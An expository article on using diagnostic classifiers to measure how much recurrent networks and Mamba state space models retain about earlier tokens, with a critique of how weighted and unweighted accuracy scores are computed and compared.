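# Diagnostic classifiers as a test of what recurrent networks remember about earlier inputs, and what distorts their accuracy

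## How a recurrent network carries the past, and what a diagnostic classifier is

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a hidden state from each token to the next. Tokens are words or pieces of words in text, and single symbols in many laboratory tasks. The hidden state is a vector or matrix of numbers that summarizes the tokens read so far, and its size stays the same however long the sequence grows. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), gated recurrent units (GRUs) and state space models such as Mamba all work this way and differ mainly in how they update the state.

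A recurrent network can use an earlier token only through the information its state retains about that token. The numbers in a state are unlabeled, so a researcher can't tell by inspection which of them, if any, record the token from three steps ago. A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to recover this kind of information from the states. Researchers use its accuracy as evidence about the network's memory.

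### How the state keeps and loses content

Let x_t be the token at step t, represented as a vector, and h_t the state once the network has read it. Every recurrent network has an update of the form

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Training fixes f, and the network applies the same f at every step. In a purely recurrent network, the past can affect later outputs only through h_t. If two histories leave exactly the same state, the network will behave identically from then on.

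The state of an LSTM is a pair of vectors, h_t and the memory cell c_t. Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, gives the relation between them as h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), where o_t is an output gate with values between 0 and 1 and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Gate values near 0 can keep content of c_t out of h_t, so anyone who tests an LSTM should report which vector the classifier received. In a network with several recurrent layers, each layer has its own state and takes the output of the layer below as its x_t.

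The state's fixed size limits how much it can remember. A state of n numbers at b bits each can distinguish at most 2^(nb) histories. Fifteen numbers at 32 bits make 480 bits, and an arbitrary string over 25 symbols needs about 4.6 bits per symbol, so such a state could record at most about a hundred symbols exactly. Trained networks presumably fall well short of that. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) compares recurrent models with attention, the mechanism at the core of Transformer language models, by how they compress context. Attention stores the whole context uncompressed, so the memory and computation it needs grow with length. A recurrent model does a constant amount of computation per step, and its usefulness depends on how well the state has compressed what came before.

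The simplest recurrent networks recompute the whole state at every step and in practice often fail to learn dependencies over long distances. Gates are the usual remedy. A GRU updates its state by

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

where h̃_t is a candidate state that the GRU computes from the current token and the previous state. The update gate z_t has one value between 0 and 1 for each unit, and the network computes it afresh at each step. A unit whose gate is at 1 keeps its old value; at 0 it takes the candidate's value. In between, the old value fades. With a constant gate of 0.9 about 35% of it remains after ten steps, and with 0.5 about a tenth of one per cent, apart from anything the candidate writes back. Some authors, Hupkes among them, swap the two factors, so a gate near 1 means "keep" in one paper and "overwrite" in another.

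A state space model has no squashing function in its update:

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t

A_t determines how much of the old state survives and B_t how the current token enters. In Mamba-2, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, set it out, A_t reduces to a single number α_t between 0 and 1, which depends on the current token. One step-size parameter controls both terms, so a step that forgets more also gives the current token more weight. Because the update is linear, the trace of any past token can be written down exactly. A token read at step t' contributes to h_t the quantity

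α_t α_{t-1} ⋯ α_{t'+1} B_{t'} x_{t'}

The trace of an earlier input becomes hard to recover because later tokens add their own contributions to it and because computers round numbers. Shrinkage alone would lose no information in exact arithmetic, since a classifier could scale the trace back up.

The two updates are closely related. Gu and Dao proved that with a one-dimensional state and suitable constants, their model becomes h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, a gated recurrent update whose gate g_t depends only on the current input. They also showed that dependence on the input matters for memory, using a selective copying task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A state space layer with constant A and B reached 18.3% accuracy. In the same architecture, accuracy rose to 97.0% when the parameters varied with the token, so that the layer could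 admit some tokens and ignore others.

Large language models now include layers of this kind, which makes an old question about GRUs relevant again. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two open models that combine Mamba-2 layers with attention. The smaller one, Lightning, started from the weights of Nemotron 3 Nano. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) breaks Nano's 52 layers down into 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and only 6 attention layers. A mixture-of-experts layer processes each token separately, so it moves no information between positions. Although the Mamba state has a fixed size, one cached page of it in NVIDIA's serving set-up takes at least as much memory as the attention records of about 4,000 tokens.

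A hybrid model, however, also has attention layers, which can access earlier tokens directly. It can therefore correctly repeat a name from the start of a document without having kept that name in any recurrent state. Correct behaviour is weaker evidence of what the state contains than it would be in a pure GRU, so there is more reason to examine the state itself.

### The arithmetic study and its rule

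Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema introduced the name "diagnostic classifier" in a short workshop paper, *Diagnostic Classifiers* (2016), and extended the work in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* (2017). Several other groups independently developed similar methods at about the same time.

A researcher trains a network on its task, freezes it, runs it on a set of sequences, and saves its state at every step. The researcher then assigns each step a target value, based on a hypothesis about what the network keeps track of, and trains a small model to predict the target from the state. Finally, the researcher measures how well the small model predicts the target on sequences left out of its training.

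Hupkes and colleagues turned to diagnostic classifiers after inspecting plots of a GRU's hidden units. Two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the correct operation switched between adding and subtracting, but the plots could not show whether the network actually computed the switch. Inspecting units one at a time also misses anything that several units encode together. A classifier takes all the units as input and returns a number.

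Their networks evaluated bracketed sums. The vocabulary had 25 words: the integers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and the two brackets. The GRUs read an expression symbol by symbol, and a linear output layer predicted its value from the final state. The training set had 3,000 expressions of each length: one, two, four, five and seven numerals. The test expressions had up to nine numerals, or 33 symbols including brackets and operators. Most of the 20 GRUs generalised well, with errors that grew slowly with length, and the analysis focused on the best of them.

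How might a network do this one symbol at a time? The authors wrote down two procedures. Under the recursive strategy, the network works out each bracket separately. When a new bracket opens it puts the result so far aside on a stack, starts again from zero, and combines the two results when the bracket closes. Under the cumulative strategy it adds or subtracts each number from a single running total as soon as the number arrives. That requires no store of partial results, only a record of the earlier operators, since a minus in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside it. For the expression ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), whose value is −1, the two strategies imply different contents along the way:

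| Just read | Recursive result | Cumulative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| the two brackets after the first minus | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| the last bracket | −1 | −1 |

Each column is a sequence of targets. The researchers trained one linear model to predict the recursive result from the state, another to predict the cumulative result, and a third to predict the mode, meaning whether the next number should be added or subtracted. (The first two output a number, so strictly they perform regression, but the name "classifier" covers them too.) The researchers chose linear models so that the diagnostic model would read out what is in the state without carrying out a complex computation of its own.

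On 5,000 expressions with nine numerals, the predictions correlated with the cumulative targets at 0.95 and with the recursive targets at 0.52. The mode classifier was right 98 to 100% of the time on expressions of up to five numerals, and 93% of the time at nine. The two correlations are more persuasive together than either would be alone, because both came from the same states and the same type of model. The two sets of targets coincide at some steps, as the table shows, and a state that held only the running total would probably still predict the recursive result to some extent. The correlation of 0.52 therefore does not mean that the network half follows the recursive strategy.

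The hypothesis that the networks use the cumulative strategy scored 0.95 but was still wrong in its details. In a right-branching expression such as ( 3 + ( 1 + ( −2 + 4 ) ) ), all the brackets close at the end, when no numbers are left to add, so the cumulative strategy should not need its stack of operators. Yet the classifiers did poorly on such expressions and very well on left-branching ones, where the stack should matter most. Hupkes later tested a refinement in which the network uses a stack only for brackets that follow a minus sign. New classifiers could predict from the states of virtually all the networks whether the current position was within the scope of a minus.

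Many later readers have interpreted accuracy by a rule that comes from this work. Hupkes and colleagues wrote that high accuracy "indicates that the hypothesised information is indeed computed by the network", while "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Each inference can fail, for different reasons, and each needs a separate test.

The arithmetic study also does not test memory for particular tokens. Many input sequences produce a running total of 6, and a network that keeps the total can discard the numerals that produced it. To test whether the state retains the token from three steps back, the classifier has to be trained to predict that token.

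### Three meanings of "the network stores token x"

If a classifier recovers the earlier token, the natural conclusion that the network stores it can mean three different things.

The weakest claim is that the state carries information about the token, meaning that someone who knew h_t and had unlimited means of decoding it could guess x_{t'} better than someone who did not. This claim is only about the statistical relation between states and tokens. In a purely recurrent network, the outputs alone can sometimes establish it. If changing an early token changes a much later output while the tokens in between stay the same, the difference must have passed through the state.

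A stronger claim is that a simple classifier can read the token, for instance by taking a weighted sum of the units. This depends on how the information is encoded as well as whether it is present. Suppose a network records a yes-or-no fact by giving two units the same sign for yes and opposite signs for no, with all four combinations equally common. The state then determines the fact completely, but a linear classifier cannot read the fact from those two units, because the sign of either unit alone doesn't make yes or no more likely.

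Successfully reading information out of a network's state does not establish that the network uses it, which is usually the claim that matters most. Hupkes found single units in her arithmetic networks that each predicted almost perfectly whether the current position was within the scope of a minus. She could not say whether such a unit was part of the working solution, a safeguard against noise, or a leftover from earlier training. To settle that, a researcher has to intervene by changing the state and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

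Recent work on state space models separates these questions. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for intermediate concepts in Mamba models, such as an unstated place name needed to answer a question. They decoded the states using the model's own derivatives, without training a classifier on labels. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, they recovered these concepts better from the recurrent state than from the activations passed between layers, on all six families of tasks. Editing the internal activations could often bring a substituted concept into the model's output, but on two-step questions the edited models frequently produced that concept itself instead of the answer that should have followed from it.

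## Training classifiers to recover earlier tokens

To test memory for particular tokens, researchers train a classifier to identify x_{t'}, the token the network read at an earlier step t', from the hidden state h_t. Plotting accuracy against the distance d = t − t' gives a retention curve. Researchers make most of the choices that shape this curve before they train any classifier.

### Choosing and recording the states

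The network's weights have to stay fixed while the classifier trains. If training the classifier also updated them, the network would learn to keep the token because of the test, and the result would no longer describe the original network. For this reason, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, froze pretrained Mamba language models and trained only the model that reads their states.

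Recording the state after each token is trivial for a GRU with 15 units but much harder for the Mamba-2 models examined in *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026). One of these models has 8 billion parameters and 56 layers, and each layer's state contains 1,048,576 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the states for a single position take up about 235 megabytes, so storing them for all the training data, up to 768,000 positions, would have required up to about 180 terabytes. The team ran the language model on one GPU and trained the classifiers on another as the states arrived, without writing them to disk.

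Classifiers for an LSTM can be trained on the hidden state h_t, the memory cell c_t or the gates. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, compared all of these in a two-layer language model, using classifiers that predicted whether the main verb of a sentence was singular or plural. On sentences where the language model preferred the correct verb form, mean accuracy in the second layer was 0.90 from h_t, 0.91 from c_t and 0.86 or 0.87 from the gates. In the first layer it was 0.74 from h_t and 0.76 from c_t, so the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of vector. But grammatical number is a single bit that the model needs to predict the verb, and h_t and c_t may differ more in how well they preserve the identity of a distant token. Training a second set of classifiers takes little extra work, so it makes sense to test both. Csordás, Manning and colleagues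 (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, avoided the choice by studying GRUs, which have only one state.

In a Mamba layer, a classifier can be trained on the recurrent state, the convolutional state or the output. The convolutional state holds the last few inputs to a short convolution. The layer computes its output from the recurrent state in a way that depends on the current token, so a classifier trained on the output tests what the layer passes on at that moment, which may be much less than the state contains. Hossain and colleagues used the recurrent and convolutional states together. The convolutional state may be enough to recover the tokens just before t, so studies of longer memory should also report results from the recurrent state alone.

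Reading only some of the layers can considerably reduce the number of earlier words recovered. Wang and Reid gave Mamba-2 lists of 80 words and counted an earlier word as recovered if it ranked in the top five of their readout at any layer they examined. Over the last quarter of the list, they recovered an average of 3.1 words when they read 23 layers and 6.7 when they read 63.

### Choosing the tokens to recover

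A classifier can choose among the whole vocabulary or among a few tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), an analysis of two Transformer language models, used the whole vocabulary. The study trained a linear classifier for every layer and for each of five positions, from three tokens back to one token ahead. Its sample of 428,000 tokens provides an average of about 13 training examples per vocabulary item for Llama 2 (32,000 items) and about three for Llama 3 (128,000 items). Word frequencies are very uneven, so many items probably had no examples. Including the position one token ahead is useful in any test of this kind because the network hasn't read that token yet, so accuracy there measures prediction rather than memory.

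Yarden and colleagues wanted to know why Mamba-2 models often fail to look up an entry in a long phone book even when the prompt names the person in advance. A ten-digit number is an awkward target for a classifier, so in this experiment they replaced the phone numbers with professions from a set of 20, each a single token for both of their models. They drew the professions uniformly at random, so the surrounding text doesn't help predict them and guessing is right 5% of the time. They recorded the state right after the named person's profession and again after later professions in the list, at up to 64 evenly spaced points per prompt. They then trained one 20-way linear classifier per layer on all these points together.

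These classifiers recover the profession of the person named in the prompt, however far back it appeared. Recovering the token exactly d steps back is harder because the state must preserve order as well as identity. A network could retain the word "doctor" but not whether it came seven or eight tokens ago, and the classifier for d = 7 would then fail even though the word is still in the state. A target defined by its role is therefore better for testing whether a network keeps the one item it needs, though fixed distances suit claims about how long it retains its input in general.

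Results for some tokens may not carry over to others. Hossain and colleagues reconstructed whole passages from Mamba's states and checked which tokens were missing. Reconstructions from a 130-million-parameter model omitted 50.8% of the numbers in 256-token stretches of news text, the highest rate of any part of speech. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the figure was 22.7%. The categories Mamba lost most often tended to consist of tokens that were rare in its training data. A test restricted to the most common tokens, which is the easiest kind to run, will therefore tend to overestimate what a language model retains.

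### Splitting by sequence, training and testing

Researchers should split training and test data by sequence, because states from neighbouring steps of the same sequence can be nearly identical. In the phone-book experiment they also share a label, since the named person's profession is the same throughout the prompt. If the states were split at random, the test set would contain near copies of training examples, and the classifier could score well by recognising the prompt. Yarden and colleagues generated 15,000 prompts, used 80% for training and kept all the states from any one prompt on the same side of the split.

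Testing on held-out data is especially important when the states are large. If each state contains over a million numbers and there are at most 768,000 training examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training set perfectly, even with random labels, so its accuracy on that set is not evidence that the network remembers earlier tokens.

In artificial tasks, the same sequence can also appear twice by chance. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences of one to nine symbols from a set of 30, and excluded from their 5,000 test sequences any that appeared among the million training sequences. But there are only 27,000 possible sequences of three symbols, and a million random draws spread evenly over nine lengths will include nearly all of them, so the test set must consist almost entirely of longer sequences. This does no harm if researchers report accuracy separately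 for each length.

Before training, it helps to rescale every number in the state to a common mean and spread, because units with large values would otherwise dominate. The scaling has to come from the training data and stay the same during testing. Yarden and colleagues estimated it from 4,096 states and then froze it. They also kept the 20 professions equally frequent in the training batches. At test time they removed the limit of 64 states per prompt. A classifier trained on mixed distances can still yield a retention curve if the researcher sorts the test states by distance, then computes the accuracy and counts the examples at each distance.

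### One classifier or many

A binary classifier predicts whether, for example, the token at step t' was "jump". A set of them shows which tokens the state retains, and each needs relatively few examples. But most tokens are absent from a given position most of the time, so a classifier that always predicts "no" may be right nine times out of ten. Two classifiers can also both predict "yes" for the same position. A multi-class classifier has to pick one token, and its chance level is easy to state when the labels are equally common. It is the better default when the list of possible tokens is short and balanced. Its overall accuracy can hide large differences between tokens, but a researcher can find them by computing accuracy for each token.

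Separate classifiers for each time step can adapt to changes in how the network encodes a token, but each gets only one example per sequence. A single classifier trained on all time steps pooled together gets many more examples, but works only if the encoding stays roughly constant. Giulianelli and colleagues found that pooled classifiers for grammatical number did best at or just after the subject and the verb, and worse in between, even though the language model often went on to choose the right verb form. They then trained a classifier for each step separately and tested it at every other step. On correctly processed sentences, the classifiers for the steps between subject and verb transferred well to one another, while the one for the subject's own step transferred badly. They inferred that the LSTM encodes number in at least two ways, one around the subject and another in the steps that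 follow. The dip in the pooled scores, which could easily be mistaken for forgetting, was therefore at least partly due to a change of encoding. Testing classifiers across steps takes little extra work, and if they transfer well there is little reason not to pool.

Choosing between linear and non-linear classifiers involves a similar trade-off. A linear classifier's success is easier to attribute to the network's state, but it can miss tokens that the state stores non-linearly, as happened with the smallest GRUs that Csordás and colleagues tested.

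Hossain and colleagues used the most complex of the non-linear decoders, an entire Mamba language model. They loaded the saved state into it and trained it to reproduce the original text token by token. With the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between original and reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for passages of four tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. They trained a separate decoder for each length so that one trained on short passages would not distort the scores for long ones. A decoder this large has learned a lot about English and can fill gaps with plausible words, which makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. The findings on position are also inconsistent. According to the text, tokens at the start of a sequence went missing up to six times as often as those at the end, but the caption of the corresponding plot reports more errors at later positions. Generating the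 text in order may itself cause more errors towards the end, since an early mistake displaces everything after it. The design is better suited to comparing passages of different lengths than to measuring the effect of distance within one.

For most purposes, a linear classifier is a reasonable starting point, with a small non-linear one added for comparison. A large gap in accuracy between them suggests that the result depends partly on how the network encodes the earlier tokens.

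### Pairs of time steps in the SCAN study

Ulmer, Hupkes and Bruni (2019), in *Assessing incrementality in sequence-to-sequence models*, applied the binary approach to every pair of time steps. They wanted to know whether networks process language incrementally, as people appear to, by integrating each word as soon as it arrives. In their networks, an encoder reads a command and a decoder writes out the corresponding actions. Without attention, the decoder gets information about the command only through the encoder's last state, whereas attention gives it access to the encoder's state at every step. They reasoned that an encoder with attention does not need to carry earlier words forward, so its states should contain less information about them than those of an encoder without attention.

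The commands came from SCAN, an artificial dataset in which "jump thrice and look" translates into three jumps and a look. The experiment used a version that tests whether a model that has seen the word "jump" only by itself in training can handle it in longer commands. (The main text names this version, but a caption names one built around "left".) The experiment included 15 LSTMs with attention and 15 without. All had a single layer of 128 units and were trained for 50 rounds with identical settings.

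The authors trained a separate classifier for each combination of a step t after the first, an earlier step t', and one of the k = 5 most frequent tokens. Each classifier decides from the network's state at t whether that token appeared at t'. For example, with t = 4, t' = 1 and the token "jump", the training examples are the states after the fourth word of many commands, labeled yes if the command began with "jump" and no otherwise. Because no labels usually far outnumber yes labels, the authors used class weighting, which makes errors on the rarer label count more in training.

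There are T(T−1)/2 pairs of steps in a command of T tokens, so the procedure requires

k T(T−1)/2

classifiers, or 105 for seven tokens. The formula in the paper gives a different number. It is a double sum in which t runs from 2 to T and t' runs from t − 1 to t:

Σ_{t=2}^{T} Σ_{t'=t−1}^{t} k = 2k(T−1)

For seven tokens, the formula gives 60. It covers only the previous token and the current one, and the description rules out the current one. The inner sum should presumably run from 1 to t − 1, which gives 105. Ulmer and colleagues printed the same formula in the preprint and the workshop proceedings, so their verbal description or released code is a better guide for anyone repeating the test.

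The paper cites earlier work with linear classifiers but does not specify its own classifiers or how the commands were divided between training and testing them. It is also unclear whether the five tokens are the most common overall or at each step. This matters because a SCAN command can't begin with "and", for example, so a classifier for "and" at step 1 would be right every time by predicting "no".

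Two scores combine the classifiers' accuracies. Unweighted accuracy is the average over all classifiers. Distance-weighted accuracy, spelled "weighed" in the paper, gives more weight to classifiers whose targets lie further back, and was meant to credit networks that retain a token for many steps.

The networks with attention translated significantly more commands correctly, yet the two kinds of network had very similar distance-weighted accuracy. The plot omits the unweighted scores because they did not differ substantially from the weighted ones. According to a caption, all the differences between the two kinds of network are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Even a small difference in accuracy can be significant with 15 networks of each kind if it is consistent.

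Ulmer and colleagues thought that both kinds of network might be equally good at storing past tokens, but considered it more likely that the commands, which averaged 6.8 tokens, were too short to show a difference. A rough calculation supports this explanation. SCAN uses 13 different words, so seven words carry at most 26 bits, and the state has 128 numbers in which to store them. The GRUs of Csordás and colleagues stored more in a smaller state. With 48 units, they repeated sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, without error 95% of the time.

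Short inputs would explain why neither network had to forget. They don't explain why the encoder with attention kept words it didn't need to carry, but training doesn't penalise an encoder for keeping old content when there is plenty of room. An LSTM with random weights might even retain six or seven words about as well, in which case the similarity between the two networks would be mostly due to their architecture rather than what they learned.

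The scores may also have been similar because the measure is insensitive. Classifiers that can do well without memory, by using rare tokens or the regular grammar of the commands, would raise both averages equally. And 30 of the 105 classifiers for a seven-word command concern the immediately preceding word, while only five concern the word six steps back, where a difference is most likely to appear. Retention curves for longer commands would help decide between these explanations. If command length was the obstacle, the curves for the two architectures should separate as distance grows. If the classifiers were succeeding without memory, they would do about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one.

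### The integration ratio

The same study introduced a measure that needs no classifier. It compares the actual state with two hypothetical ones, which the researcher gets by running the update f with either the previous state or the current token replaced by zeros:

Δx_t = ‖h_t − f(0, x_t)‖²

Δh_t = ‖h_t − f(h_{t-1}, 0)‖²

Δx_t is large when removing the history changes the state a great deal, and Δh_t is large when removing the current token does. (The symbols are easy to confuse, because each names the input that stays in place.) The integration ratio is the average of their quotient over the sequence:

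φ = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{t=2}^{T} Δx_t / Δh_t

A score above 1 means the state depends more on earlier tokens than on the current one, and a score below 1 means the reverse. An encoder that ignored all earlier tokens would score 0.

A second version gives the quotient at step t the weight (T − t)/t and divides by the sum of the weights. The weights are meant to reflect the idea that taking in new words matters more early in a sentence, and preserving old ones matters more towards the end. In a seven-word command, the weights for steps 2 to 7 are 2.5, 1.33, 0.75, 0.4, 0.17 and 0. The second word therefore gets almost half of the total weight, and the final state gets none, even though it is the only encoder state the decoder receives in a network without attention. The paper does not specify which version it plots.

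Both kinds of network favoured history over the current word, but those with attention did so less. In plots of individual commands, the ratio for the encoder with attention dropped sharply at the word "after", which separates two instructions. Ulmer and colleagues interpreted this as the encoder erasing much of the first instruction before reading the second.

That interpretation fits poorly with the classifier results. If the encoder had erased the first instruction, classifiers applied to later states should have had trouble recovering its words, and the average for networks with attention should have been lower. But the average may be too coarse to show the loss, since only some commands contain "after". Or the state may change a lot at "after" without losing the earlier words, because the ratio measures only how far the state moves, and its content can stay recoverable even when it moves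 far. The authors could have checked by comparing classifier accuracy just before and just after that word.

The ratio has other weaknesses. The network has never received a vector of zeros as an input word, so its response to one may be erratic. The formula treats an LSTM as a function of only h_{t-1} and x_t, although the memory cell also carries history from step to step. Unless c_{t-1} is set to zero as well, much of the past will remain in the supposedly empty state.

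### Memory scores and task accuracy across two architectures

Finally, Ulmer and colleagues correlated their measures with each other and with the share of commands that each network translated correctly. Distance-weighted accuracy had a substantial negative correlation with success on the task. Taken at face value, this means that networks that remember more about earlier words perform worse. Ulmer and colleagues concluded that storing more about previous inputs does not lead to better performance, but they warned against reading the correlation causally and suggested that attention was responsible for it.

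Their warning deserves more weight than their conclusion. The correlation appears to pool all 30 networks, and the two architectures differ in task accuracy to begin with. For two groups of equal size, the covariance of any two measures A and B over the pooled set is

average covariance within the groups + (difference in mean A × difference in mean B) / 4

The second term can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose that memory and task accuracy are unrelated within each architecture, but that networks with attention score four standard deviations higher on the task and one standard deviation lower on memory. The pooled correlation is then −0.4. These numbers are made up, but they are consistent with the published pattern. With 15 networks in each group, the difference in memory would be statistically significant, but the two averages would still look very similar on a plot if the standard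 deviation were small.

The same objection applies to the other correlations. Distance-weighted accuracy rose with a third measure in the study, the average distance between states that follow the same two-word sequence and one further word. Better memory would explain this if states that retain more of the past differ more according to what came before those two words, but a difference between architectures could also explain it. Computing each correlation within the 15 networks of one kind would remove the problem, although with so few networks only a correlation beyond about ±0.51 would be significant.

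A better way to relate memory to performance is to keep the network the same and vary the input. Yarden and colleagues inserted the word "target" in front of the relevant entry in the phone book. On long phone books, the extra word more than doubled the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the version with professions, it also made the right profession easier to recover from the recurrent state, and from considerably earlier layers. Since the weights were identical in both conditions, a difference between architectures can't explain why retention and performance improved together.

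## Averaging over distances: why weighted and unweighted accuracy can disagree

Unweighted and distance-weighted accuracy combine the results of the same classifiers, but they can rank networks in opposite orders because each distance can contribute more to one score than to the other.

### The two formulas

In a sequence of T tokens, distance d occurs in T − d pairs. Let a_d be the average accuracy of all classifiers at distance d, including those that test for different tokens. With every sum running from d = 1 to T − 1, unweighted accuracy is

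U = Σ (T − d) a_d / Σ (T − d)

and distance-weighted accuracy is

W = Σ d (T − d) a_d / Σ d (T − d)

The denominators are T(T − 1)/2 and T(T − 1)(T + 1)/6, or 21 and 56 for seven tokens.

The formula for W is an assumption, because Ulmer and colleagues, who introduced the score, wrote only that they weigh a classifier's accuracy "based on the distance". The simplest reading is that each accuracy is weighted by d and the total is divided by the sum of the weights. This resembles the weights they wrote out for their integration ratio, which are also built from linear terms and normalised, but only their code could show whether they used it here.

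For seven tokens, the distances contribute to the two scores as follows:

| Distance | Pairs | Share of unweighted score | Share of weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 5 | 23.8% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 19.0% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 2 | 9.5% | 17.9% |
| 6 | 1 | 4.8% | 10.7% |

More than half of the unweighted score comes from tokens one or two steps back. The weighted score depends mostly on the middle distances, because the total weight of distance d is d(T − d). This product is the same for d and T − d, so the six pairs at distance 1 together count as much as the single pair at distance 6.

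### The difference is a covariance

Suppose someone draws a pair of time steps at random, with every pair equally likely. Let d be its distance and a the accuracy of its classifier. Then U is the mean of a, and W is the mean of the product d·a divided by the mean of d. By the definition of covariance,

mean(d·a) = mean(d) mean(a) + Cov(d, a)

Dividing by mean(d) and subtracting U gives

W − U = Cov(d, a) / mean(d), with mean(d) = (T + 1)/3

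The two scores differ exactly when accuracy covaries with distance. If the weighted score is lower, accuracy tends to fall as distance grows.

The same derivation works for any set of weights w, with w in place of d. If Ulmer and colleagues used the square of the distance, for instance, the gap would change size, but a steadily falling retention curve would still score lower with weighting than without it.

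When the retention curve is a straight line, each score equals the accuracy at one particular distance. Unweighted accuracy is the height of the line at d = (T + 1)/3, and weighted accuracy is its height at d = T/2. For seven tokens these distances are 2.67 and 3.5, less than one step apart. If accuracy changes by s per step, the gap between the scores is

W − U = s(T − 2)/6

If accuracy falls by half a percentage point per step of distance, the weighted and unweighted scores differ by only 0.4 points with seven tokens but by 6.5 points with 80. Both scores also change with the sequence length T, even when accuracy at each distance stays the same, so scores from tests with different sequence lengths are not comparable.

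### Four retention curves

The curves below are invented, for sequences of seven tokens:

| Distance | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| **Unweighted** | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.853 | 0.810 |
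| **Weighted** | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.870 | 0.802 |

Network A has higher unweighted accuracy than network B (0.833 versus 0.800) but lower weighted accuracy (0.750 versus 0.800). Both rankings are valid, because A's states are better for recovering the last two tokens but worse for anything more than three steps back, and the two averages weight those ranges differently.

For network C, accuracy rises with distance as 0.80 + 0.02d, and the weighted score is higher than the unweighted one. Some real recurrent networks also remember the oldest items best. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, trained networks to read a list of 64, 128 or 256 random numbers and then judge whether each number in a second list had appeared in the first. State space models with a constant A and B were most accurate for numbers at the start of the first list, which are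 also the furthest away at any moment of the test. An LSTM on the same task was about equally accurate for all positions, like network B.

Network D's classifiers are accurate at the shortest and longest distances but less accurate in between. Its two scores are nearly equal, and each is within one percentage point of network B's, yet at distance 3 its classifiers are right only 60% of the time. Equal scores mean that accuracy has no overall linear trend with distance, but it can still vary widely from one distance to another.

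Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found curves of this shape in two Mamba language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts listed up to 128 short statements of the form "Mike likes Sara", and the models then had to complete one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements near the start and the end, and the dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb. Like Morita, they measured the models' own answers, so their curves also depend on how well the models use their states. A classifier trained on the states might give a different curve.

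### Reversals and hidden curves in published results

Rankings of language models show the same kind of reversal. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models at six input lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and ranked them by two averages, one weighted toward short inputs and the other toward long ones. Qwen2, with 72 billion parameters, scored 96.9% at the shortest length and 53.7% at the longest, while the much smaller GLM4 went from 94.7% to 83.1%. Qwen2 led by 92.3% to 91.7% on the first average, but GLM4 led by 88.0% to 79.6% on the second. These averages are taken over input lengths instead of distances within an input, but the arithmetic is the same.

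The study also shows why describing weights in words is not enough. Hsieh and colleagues described the weights as increasing linearly with sequence length. Each length is double the one before, but their published averages match weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Weights proportional to the number of tokens would give the longest inputs 51% of the total weight instead of 29%, and would lower Qwen2's score from 79.6 to 70.1.

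An average can also hide poor recall at every distance. Research on echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random weights and a trained linear output layer, has long used a score called memory capacity. For each delay, researchers train a linear readout to reproduce the input from that many steps ago and compute the squared correlation between its output and the true input. The score is the sum of these values, with each delay counting once. *Edge of Stability Echo State Network* (Ceni and Gallicchio, 2023) compared several networks of 100 units, for which the maximum score is 100. A network with an orthogonal matrix of recurrent weights averaged 89.4, but it reconstructed the input poorly even one step back. Its high score came from mild correlations at very long delays.

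For linear echo state networks, the total is even less informative. *Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2023) brings together proofs that almost every such network with N units has a memory capacity of exactly N when its weights are random, its dynamics are stable and its inputs are uncorrelated. A delay line, which shifts past inputs from one unit to the next, also has a total of N. The two differ only in how recall changes with distance. The delay line reproduces the last N inputs perfectly and nothing older, whereas recall in a random network can decline gradually.

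### Choosing a score

Unweighted accuracy measures how well classifiers recover a token when every pair of time steps is equally likely. It suits a general description of what the states contain, as long as the reader knows that near tokens dominate the average. Distance-weighted accuracy is more useful for comparing networks that all retain the last token or two almost perfectly, since it gives those easy cases less influence. Researchers interested in memory over the longest distances tested should report accuracy at those distances directly, because neither score measures it well.

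A third option is to average the retention curve, weighting each distance equally, as memory capacity does. This gives 0.75 for network A and 0.83 for network D, whose perfect score at distance 6 now counts for a sixth of the total. When the retention curve is a straight line, this average equals the distance-weighted score.

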